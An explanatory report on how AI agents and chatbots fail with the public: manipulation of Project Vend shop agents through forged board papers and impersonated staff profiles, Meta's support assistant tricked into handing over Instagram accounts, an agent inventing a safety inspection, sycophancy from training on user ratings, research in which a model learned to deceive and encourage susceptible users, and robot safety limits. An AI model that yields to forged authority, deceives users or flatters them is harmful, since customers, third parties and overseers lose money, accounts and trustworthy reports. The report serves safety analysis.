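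A customer can keep sending a chatbot messages with little effort. If each message had a 1% chance of producing a bad decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad decision in 140 messages would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about three in four. Real messages are not independent, because people build on what worked before, so the chance per message may rise as the conversation goes on. A developer who tests a chatbot only with single messages will probably overestimate how well it resists persistent customers.

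After a week the journalists got the newer model, with Seymour Cash in charge, and for a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the same reporter showed Claudius forged company papers in which a board suspended Seymour Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the decision after the two discussed it, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents' history had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals.

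That may be part of the explanation, but Seymour Cash also got its evidence through the agent it was supervising. A supervisor built on another company's model would have seen the same forged papers. Using a different model can reduce shared errors of judgement, but detecting a good forgery requires separate evidence, such as a call to one of the supposed board members.

Newer agents seem harder to fool in this way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, before a conference. One sent a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. But when dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and had to order everything the night before. Rejecting one forgery is limited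 evidence that Vendo would reject another, and a large number of simultaneous requests was enough to cause the ordering problems without any forgery.

### Losses outside the laboratory

Jake Moffatt did nothing unusual either. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt bore the loss until a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member dismissed the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should check one part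 of a website against another. Air Canada had no adequate check that the chatbot's answers matched its policy. (People often cite the case as a failure of a language model, but the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.)

In 2026, BMW Toronto's AI system, "Quinn", sent Zach Giacomelli a text message offering C$27,162.79 for the 2021 BMW he was selling back to the dealer, according to The Drive. Carscoops adds that he didn't know Quinn was an AI system and that the offer was about $7,000 too high. BMW Toronto at first refused to pay but honoured the offer after press attention. The dealer needed to cap the offer based on the car's valuation or have an employee approve it before it went out. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the assistant of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, also made pricing errors, because a language model doesn't have current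 prices unless the company connects it to a live price database.

Pranks have attracted more attention but have often done less harm. In December 2023 a visitor got a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer had not stopped the chatbot from making offers, but the chatbot could not complete a sale and the dealer did not honour the deal, so the main harm was embarrassment. A month later, a customer who could not get help with a missing parcel got the chatbot of the parcel company DPD to swear at him and write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chat and told Sky News that an error had followed a system update, according to TweakTown. Testing the chatbot after the update, or filtering its messages, might have prevented this.

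According to an anonymous social media post, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the case in terms of apparent authority, a legal doctrine that can hold a company to promises made by someone it has allowed to appear to speak for it. The owner could have avoided much of the argument by limiting the chatbot to discounts from an approved list.

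At Taco Bell, handing a customer over to an employee seems to have worked as a control. The chain had voice AI taking drive-through orders at more than 500 restaurants by August 2025, when PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reported complaints about glitches and practical jokes, including an order for 18,000 cups of water. The system passed that customer to an employee almost instantly, according to International Business Times UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's*, and the order took up a little of the employee's time.

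Handing customers over to staff works only if an employee is free. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that the system was in more than 890 restaurants and that employees intervened in 30% of test orders, compared with 3% at Bojangles, which uses a different supplier. The lower figure may mean that the supplier's AI interprets what customers say more accurately, but a system that never handed orders over when it should would also have a low intervention rate.

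The most serious case of 2026 harmed people who were not in the conversation. In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could handle account problems. Around the end of May, hackers got it to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. They shared the method on Telegram and advertised stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. They also posted AI-generated images from the Obama White House's dormant account. A Meta spokesman said on a Monday that the company had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day.

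The hackers were using the assistant, and the account holders were third parties who bore the loss. According to MacRumors (2026), some account holders could not recover their accounts through the AI and had no way to speak to a person. Two controls appear to have been missing or inadequate: a proof-of-ownership check that the assistant could not waive, and a way to appeal to a person. If transferring an account had required confirmation through the contact details already on file, fooling the assistant would not have been enough to take it.

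### Controls inside and outside the conversation

Andon Labs' agents originally saw only the names of Slack users, so some customers made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person still had to make the final purchase, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The report, which covers seven vending machines and more than 500 users, also found that agents gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to.

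| Control | Does it depend on the model's judgement? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | Yes | The model gives more weight to what a customer says |
| A second model | Yes, the second model's | It has the same blind spots or sees the same false evidence |
| Required procedures | Yes, if they are only instructions; much less if software enforces them | The model skips a step or enters false information |
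| Approval by a person | No, but it depends on that person's judgement | The person is busy or approves everything |
| Hard limits on price, quantity or authority | No | The developer limits the wrong thing or sets the limit too high |

Telling a model not to give discounts is a bit like a warning sign, while a checkout that rejects prices below cost is closer to inherently safe design. Vend's procedures were between the two. Anthropic told Claudius to research a product before quoting a price, and it mostly seems to have done so, but nothing in the published account suggests that the checkout would have rejected a price quoted without that research. Software could require a recorded supplier price before any quote and calculate the minimum price from it.

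Hard limits also let a developer calculate the worst case. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders a day, averaging £40, and its software limits total concessions to 10% of each order. The chatbot can then give away at most £800 a day, however persuasive the customers are. Without such a limit, the maximum loss is hard to calculate. One of Andon Labs' agents invented a "happy hour" during which it offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

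A limit protects much less if it covers the wrong thing. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius began the newsroom test with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either somebody approved the purchase or the limit failed. In any case, a limit on purchases doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock already in the fridge. A limit on discounts alone would not have covered the refunds and credits that Seymour Cash approved. The limit should cover the total value customers receive without paying, in whatever form.

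A chatbot or agent can also cause harm through what it says, which a spending limit doesn't prevent. Air Canada's chatbot did so by misstating a rule. In one of Andon Labs' tests, an employee asked an agent for the vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection. There was no such document, so the agent made up an inspection date, a link and a finding that there were no fire hazards. Developers can have software insert prices, policies and documents from the company's records, so that the model chooses which one to show but doesn't write it. The model can still choose the wrong one or add a misleading sentence.

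Using a second model to monitor an agent is still useful for finding problems that nobody wrote a limit for. Andon Labs monitors its agents this way in real time, but to save money it gives the monitoring models only short stretches of the record, which often aren't enough to check whether an agent's statement is true. Longer reviews afterwards can catch more, but by then a customer may have acted on the answer.

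Strict limits mean that staff must handle the genuine exceptions, but they need not make a chatbot useless. Fortune (2024) reports that Nibble, a haggling chatbot, cut the price of a mattress from £940 to £870 for one customer and refused to go down to £500. A shop could let such a chatbot bargain freely above a minimum price that the checkout enforces. The shop would then have set the most it could lose, whatever the customer argued.

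### Whether staff who test for fun represent the public

Project Vend may provide little evidence about the public, because its customers worked for an AI company, knew how such models fail and were playing with it. Anthropic concedes that its employees are not entirely typical customers. Andon Labs reports that people at each site tried to trick the agents several times on most days, and accepts that this may make the project somewhat less realistic. The losses were also trivial, consisting of cheap snacks, metal cubes and a fish.

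The objection is right about rates, because the share of Vend customers who tried to cheat and the sums they got away with are not a reliable forecast for a supermarket's chatbot. It is much weaker against the list of failures. An agent that accepts forged papers from a journalist may also accept them from a fraudster, and forged papers are an obvious example of foreseeable misuse. Members of the public also do not each have to be as inventive as an Anthropic engineer. With Meta's assistant, some hackers found the method and others copied it from Telegram.

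Staff were easier customers than the public in some ways. They used their own names in a shared chat where colleagues could see them. One of them stopped the onion contract, and well-meaning customers at Andon Labs' sites reminded agents that they were supposed to make a profit. Anthropic's staff also grew bored, which made the shop look better over time, but a shop on a street gets new customers every day. A test with friendly insiders could therefore underestimate some problems and exaggerate others.

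The failures that needed no trickery generalize best to other deployments. Moffatt and Giacomelli were not testing anything, and Claudius invented a payment account without any customer pushing it to. The severity of a failure depends on what the agent controls. A weakness that loses a bag of chips in a snack shop can lose somebody's account in another job, so the shop provides almost no evidence of how severe failures would be elsewhere.

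Better evidence about ordinary customers could come from Andon Labs' newer businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, and Brooks reports that another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Both businesses are open to the public, but human staff serve the customers and probably deal with many odd requests before they reach the agent. To estimate how often the public causes a harmful decision, Andon Labs would have to count the ordinary conversations as well as the funny ones, and record which requests the staff handled themselves.

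## Systems that learn from the public

A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount normally affects one order. If the chatbot saves a note that this customer gets staff prices, the customer will get the discount again on the next visit without any more persuading. If the developer then trains the model on conversations that customers rated highly, the chatbot may give discounts more readily to other customers too.

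The note can be deleted because it is a stored record. The ratings are used to train the model, and there is no simple way to remove what one conversation contributed, so a developer who regrets what the model learned from them generally has to go back to an earlier version.

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack by some of them. Some of the worst posts came from Tay repeating text on request, so it is unclear how much it had learned. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users before release, but a trial with friendly users is poor evidence of how a chatbot will behave with people who want it to misbehave.

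Developers now more often collect ratings, retrain the model and test the result before releasing it. This gives them a chance to catch the kind of problem that Tay's users exposed in public.

### From one rating to a change for everyone

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on the heart symbols that users attach to replies they love. The process went roughly as follows:

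1. A user presses on a reply and chooses a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one.
2. The developers collect a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and train a second model to estimate the chance that a reply will get a heart. This is called a reward model.
3. The chatbot writes four replies to the same prompt. The reward model scores them, and the developers train the chatbot to make replies like the winner more likely. They repeat this thousands of times.
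4. The company releases the new version, and everyone who uses it gets the changed behaviour, including people who have never rated anything.

In the second step, a reply without a heart counts as a negative example, although most satisfied users probably didn't react. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions that weighted hearts differently. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

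| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes to users who weren't leaving, though no user had asked for this. One user who typed gibberish got one farewell after another. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused, and filtering the data barely helped.

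Selecting the best of four replies can spread a phrase quickly. Suppose each reply independently has a 0.72% chance of containing "bye", and the reward model always scores replies with "bye" above those without it. Then 1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴, or 2.8%, of the winning replies contain it. This matches the figure for the aggressive version only by coincidence, because the real training took many steps and did not always favour a goodbye. Still, selection of this kind can make a rare phrase about four times as common without anyone intending it.

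### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

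OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for each change's contribution, so it is unclear whether the ratings were the main cause.

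Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the automated tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it tracked sycophancy. The company's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, whereas this problem affected people who meant no harm. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update largely because a small number of users who were given it seemed to like it.

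The trial with users was weak evidence because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial whether or not its advice was sound.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, gives the number of ChatGPT users as 500 million a week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a bad decision, 5,000 people would have done so in a week.

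Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when trials with users looked good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates, having expected this one to be fairly subtle.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

An AI system can get good ratings on average and still harm a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from other language models simulating users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those 2%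 while still giving the others appropriate advice.

The model identified the users it targeted from cues in their background, which often suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

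The researchers then tried to prevent such behaviour. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when three-quarters of its training data came from safety datasets, although safety data improved its scores on the standard tests. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped doing this but began to talk users out of booking.

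Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal that a model is targeting susceptible users. Suppose the model misleads every susceptible user and nobody else. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one case. If only one user in 10,000 is susceptible, reading 1,000 conversations gives a chance of less than 10%, so a developer has to look for such users deliberately.

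The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Later work with real people has found milder effects. Meta's test with hearts produced a more cheerful tone, needless goodbyes and somewhat lower safety scores, but Han and colleagues did not report a test for targeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed success in training models not to manipulate people, and warns that rewarding true answers can backfire by rewarding subtler deception. Malicious users are also a problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of false feedback from ordinary accounts could change what a model told everyone.

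In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three collections of human choices between chatbot replies to test whether people prefer agreement. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple account that people train chatbots to flatter them.

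The finding is less reassuring for a company that learns from the general public. In Chatbot Arena, the collection of votes from users of an open website, the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In a collection designed to gather diverse values from five countries, it was −2.3 points. The gap seems to depend a great deal on who does the rating and what the developer asks them.

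A developer who stopped using ratings would still have to choose something to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an AI judge that graded replies for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour agreement. After training, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge had emphasised these values, and in 36.9% when it had favoured their opposites. One set of grading criteria called for rewarding replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. An engineer could have found that problem by reading the criteria, which is harder to do with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

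### What a chatbot remembers about its user

A chatbot with memory saves short notes from one conversation and reads some of them in the next. As *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out, a user's belief can therefore influence an answer even if the user doesn't repeat it. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies provide some evidence of a broad effect.

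In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it read notes from Mem0, a widely used memory product. With two other memory products, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% with the whole conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory products.

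The researchers think the main cause is what the notes leave out. If a user says that lying to a friend is harmless and the chatbot disagrees, a note that records only the user's opinion omits the objection. With Mem0, whether the chatbot had pushed back made almost no difference, but when users had admitted their mistake, the rate across models fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes also helped models correct their own mistakes, so deleting every memory would remove that benefit.

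*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied real chatbot use rather than artificial conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of about 90 queries each. The researchers gave five models a memory profile of each student and asked for personal advice. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% with GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference with Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

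Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented user profiles and found that inappropriate agreement rose in every one. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the increase seems to come from information about the user and not merely from the added text. In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but an average failure rate of about 30% remained.

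### Long conversations and serious harm

In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its later input, so the conversation works like a stored record. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. They estimated how much a delusional message raises the log-odds of another one k turns later, modelling the effect as β·e^(−λk), where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades.

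| Influence | β | λ | Effect after 1 turn | Effect after 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most lasting effect on it. A developer can address this last effect, for example by having the model reread a long conversation critically or start afresh. The estimates show which messages tended to follow which, but they do not prove that one caused the other. The participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study can't show how common such conversations are.

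To test newer models, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of real conversations from 18 such users and had each model write the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But length still mattered. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. (An AI judge classified the replies, and agreed with people about 78% of the time.)

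People who never used the chatbot can be at risk too. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, describe a user who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Across the study's 19 users, the researchers confirmed 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts about others, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only about 17% of these cases. The logs can't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

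Plaintiffs in court cases make stronger claims about cause, but so far these are allegations. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* concerns a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, and disputes OpenAI's defence that the constitutional right to free speech protects the company. Her husband was a third party who could not have influenced any conversation between the gunman and ChatGPT.

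In a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs or groups brought more complaints against the company, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The evidence described here shows that the possible harm from an agreeable chatbot goes well beyond flattery, but none of it shows that training on public ratings caused a death.

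### Evidence about a version that nobody uses any more

A system that learns from the public creates a problem for its own safety case:

1. The developer gathered the evidence on version A.
2. Input from the public has since produced version B, which people now use.
3. Evidence about A supports a claim about B only if the developer can bound how far B's behaviour differs.
4. So the safety case covers B only if the developer has such a bound or gathers new evidence.

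Engineers routinely assure the safety of machines that change. A car's safety case remains valid as its brake pads wear down because engineers know how fast the pads wear and when to replace them. The third premise requires the same kind of knowledge about how learning changes a system, which is much harder to get.

Suppose version A gives a harmful answer in a share a of conversations, and B answers differently from A in at most a share d of them. In the worst case, every changed answer is harmful, so B's share of harmful answers can be as high as a + d. If the developer wants no more than one harmful answer in 10,000, d has to be smaller than that. In Meta's experiment, the extra goodbyes alone changed about 2% of replies, 200 times that limit. Nearly all those goodbyes were presumably harmless, but knowing only that the new version is "98% the same" could not have established that, so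 the developer needs a bound on the harmful changes in particular.

Memory can create a version B even though the model stays the same, because a safety case concerns the behaviour of the whole system. GPT-5.2 went from 5.7% to 41.2% on the moral questions without any retraining. With memory switched on, each regular user has in effect a slightly different system, so a developer who tests only with an empty memory has tested only the system that a new customer first uses.

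### Freezing, retesting and limiting what a system learns

The simplest remedy is to stop training and keep version A. The evidence about the model then still applies, but its faults remain. A company that had frozen GPT-4o would have kept a model that showed delusional behaviour about three times as often as GPT-5.4 in the replayed conversations. A frozen model's memories can also still change, and people can still learn how to get round it. Freezing therefore works best as a temporary measure. Even a company that keeps training benefits from storing old versions. OpenAI could withdraw its update in about a day because it still had the previous model. Withdrawing a faulty memory feature could take longer, since the bad notes may remain in millions of accounts.

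Retesting before each release is better, provided that the tests cover what the training may have changed. OpenAI did retest, and missed sycophancy because it had no release test for it. A useful set of tests would include full memories, conversations hundreds of messages long, and users who seem vulnerable. It would also include at least one measure that played no part in training, since ratings tend to improve when a developer trains on ratings. Replaying old conversations, as Moore and colleagues did, lets a developer compare two versions on exactly the same messages. It does not show how users would have replied to the new version, and ratings from users who have got used to one version may not predict what they want from the next. (This is the feedback loop of performative prediction.)

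Retesting a system for rare harms takes many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harmful answer in 10,000 to two, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 235,000 conversations with each version. A company can run that many automatically, but people can't check them all, so the result depends on an AI judge, which makes mistakes. Testers can reduce the number of conversations by concentrating on situations where harm is most likely.

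Limiting what the system may learn can reduce the need for tests. A shop's chatbot could remember a customer's allergy and delivery address but not their claim to be a member of staff. Bensal and colleagues found that keeping the assistant's replies in the notes, or summarising the whole conversation, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at remembering facts. A developer could also leave out the user's profile when the user asks a medical or factual question.

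Limits on training are less dependable. Meta penalised its chatbot for drifting too far from the original model, but "bye" still became four times as common. Reducing the weight on hearts to 0.1 removed the obvious cases of repeated goodbyes, but the word was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. These measures limit the strength of the training and affect the model's final behaviour only indirectly. Filtering has a similar weakness, as the booking assistant showed.

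Limits outside the model, such as the capped checkout that Project Vend needed or a separate speed limit on a robot, hold up best after retraining because they work the same way with every version of the model. Conversation has no equally firm limit. Software can show a crisis line or end a session after some number of hours, but it must either recognise the danger first or interrupt many people who are not in danger.

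### When the law asks for a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system complies with the rules, or that alters its intended purpose. Changes to systems that keep learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device manufacturers get approval for a plan of future changes along with the device.

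Such plans are sensible if they are specific. A statement such as "The model will improve with user feedback" would cover almost anything, including the GPT-4o update. A good plan would name the data, the behaviours that must not get worse, the tests, and the results that would stop a release. Even a good plan protects only against problems that somebody thought of, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that it could have included. Ordinary chatbots also usually fall outside the high-risk rules, so this part of the Act would not have required a new assessment.

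The Machinery Regulation is stricter about physical machines. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the ways they intend a machine's behaviour to evolve. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", such as a camera system that decides when a robot must stop and keeps adjusting itself. Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts it affects. A restaurant that retrained its serving robot to pass closer to customers could therefore become responsible for showing that the robot is still safe. If the robot learned to do so by itself, the manufacturer can be held liable under product liability law.

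Neither law makes clear whether a growing store of memories counts as a modification. A cautious provider could treat it as a planned change by setting out what the system may remember and for how long, and testing the system with the fullest memory the plan allows.

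## Checking assumptions about the public in service

An assumption about the public can fail within minutes or over months. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to operate only on uncrowded pavements, and its safety case assumes that people rarely step out in front of it. When a football match ends nearby, the pavement fills up and the robot is in conditions its safety case does not cover. The robot has to detect this and react by itself. If local people gradually start stepping out twice as often, no single encounter will look unusual, so the operator can detect the change only by counting how often people step out.

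SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, covers only the first problem. Hawkins and colleagues limit it to what developers do before deployment, and leave managing safety in service to other guidance. But SACE includes a stage in which developers prepare for a system leaving its operating domain.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

A robot often can't measure the limits of its operating domain directly, so the developer has to choose something it can measure instead. In one of the York examples, a driverless car may operate only up to a certain intensity of rain. Its wipers, controlled by a rainfall sensor, switch to their rapid setting before the rain gets that heavy, so the car treats rapid wiping as the limit. A pavement robot could similarly count the people within five metres. If tests support operation among ten people, the developer might set the limit at seven to allow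 for people the sensors miss.

Some limits on which people the operating domain includes have no good proxy to measure. For example, if the domain includes children only if they are accompanied, the robot could check for an adult within two metres of each child, but it would count a stranger in a bus queue as a parent.

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to check what happens as the system approaches and crosses the edge in both directions. It may recognise the edge too early, too late, by mistake or not at all, or it may flip rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Flipping is likely among pedestrians, because a group can go from seven people to eight and back within seconds. A robot that stopped and restarted each time would confuse people nearby, so it should treat the pavement as crowded for, say, a minute after the count last exceeded the limit.

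The next concern is who controls the system during the transition. The danger is that the robot drives itself while outside its domain. This might happen if a remote worker is steering it through the football crowd, the connection drops, and the software takes over again. The York guidance classes this transition as one that should never happen.

Handing control to a person also creates problems. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can need around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after a car hands them control. A robot at walking pace would travel about 50 metres in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, lose their skills without practice, and sometimes override a system that was behaving safely.

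### Where a robot can safely stop

The developer must also define a minimum-risk strategy, which specifies what the system does outside its domain to keep the danger as low as possible. For a slow machine the obvious choice is to stop, but stopping does not always clear the way for an emergency vehicle. ERR News' *No major incidents with driverless buses in first three days* reports that two driverless buses that ran in Tallinn in 2017 were designed to halt whenever the software was uncertain, but could not yield to an emergency vehicle automatically. *'No major incidents' as driverless buses launch in Estonia* mentions an eyewitness who saw one fail to give way to a police car with its lights flashing.

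Stopping on a crossing is no better. Such TV's *Move, slowpoke! Estonian delivery robot gets a KICK from pedestrian at crosswalk* describes a delivery robot in Tallinn that stopped halfway across a two-lane road, leaving drivers to wait. Anyone who walks out to free a robot there is also exposed to the traffic.

A better strategy for a pavement robot would depend on where it is:

1. On a crossing, it leaves the road by the shorter clear route.
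2. On a pavement, it waits beside a wall, away from doors, ramps and bus stops, where a wheelchair can get past.
3. If there is no such place within reach, it moves on very slowly until it finds one, or a remote worker sends someone to collect it.
4. After hitting a person or vehicle, it gets out of the traffic, switches on its lights and stays nearby until an authorised person releases it.

The second step needs a map of suitable waiting places, and the third is safe only if the robot can do little harm at that speed. The fourth was the subject of a public dispute in Tallinn, though it may look like an unnecessary detail.

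### The Tallinn accident of 26 October 2026

A delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

Starship Technologies, which operates the robot for the delivery company Bolt, blamed a misread signal. Its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said it was dark and an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light had interfered with the robot's detection. He also said a light sensor had not worked properly, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists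 the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up as another factor. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

The robot made a mistake about a traffic light, but the harm also depended on an assumption about people. A robot that crosses roads can hardly avoid relying on drivers to brake when it gets something wrong, and this driver did brake. But the robot's safety also depended on braking hurting nobody, an assumption that proved false and that developers could easily leave unstated.

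A little mechanics shows how weak that assumption is for a bus. A passenger who stands still, without holding on, starts to topple forwards when the bus slows by more than

a = g × b/h

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, h is the height of the passenger's centre of mass, and b is how far the front foot is ahead of it. With b at 15 centimetres and h at one metre, a is about 1.5 metres per second squared. Emergency braking can easily be three times as hard. Passengers can save themselves by grabbing a rail or taking a step, but not all of them will manage it in time. Hard braking by other vehicles is therefore a hazard that a delivery company should count, even when nothing touches the robot.

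Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, reports that the transport company and Starship disagree about what happened next. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," an official told the Estonian broadcaster ERR, as quoted by Wilkins. The transport company said that leaving an accident without meeting the legal duties of those involved may be an offence. Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled. According to 凤凰网, he said it stayed for about ten minutes, then contacted the support team and moved off the road. In The Machine Record's slightly different account, telemetry showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

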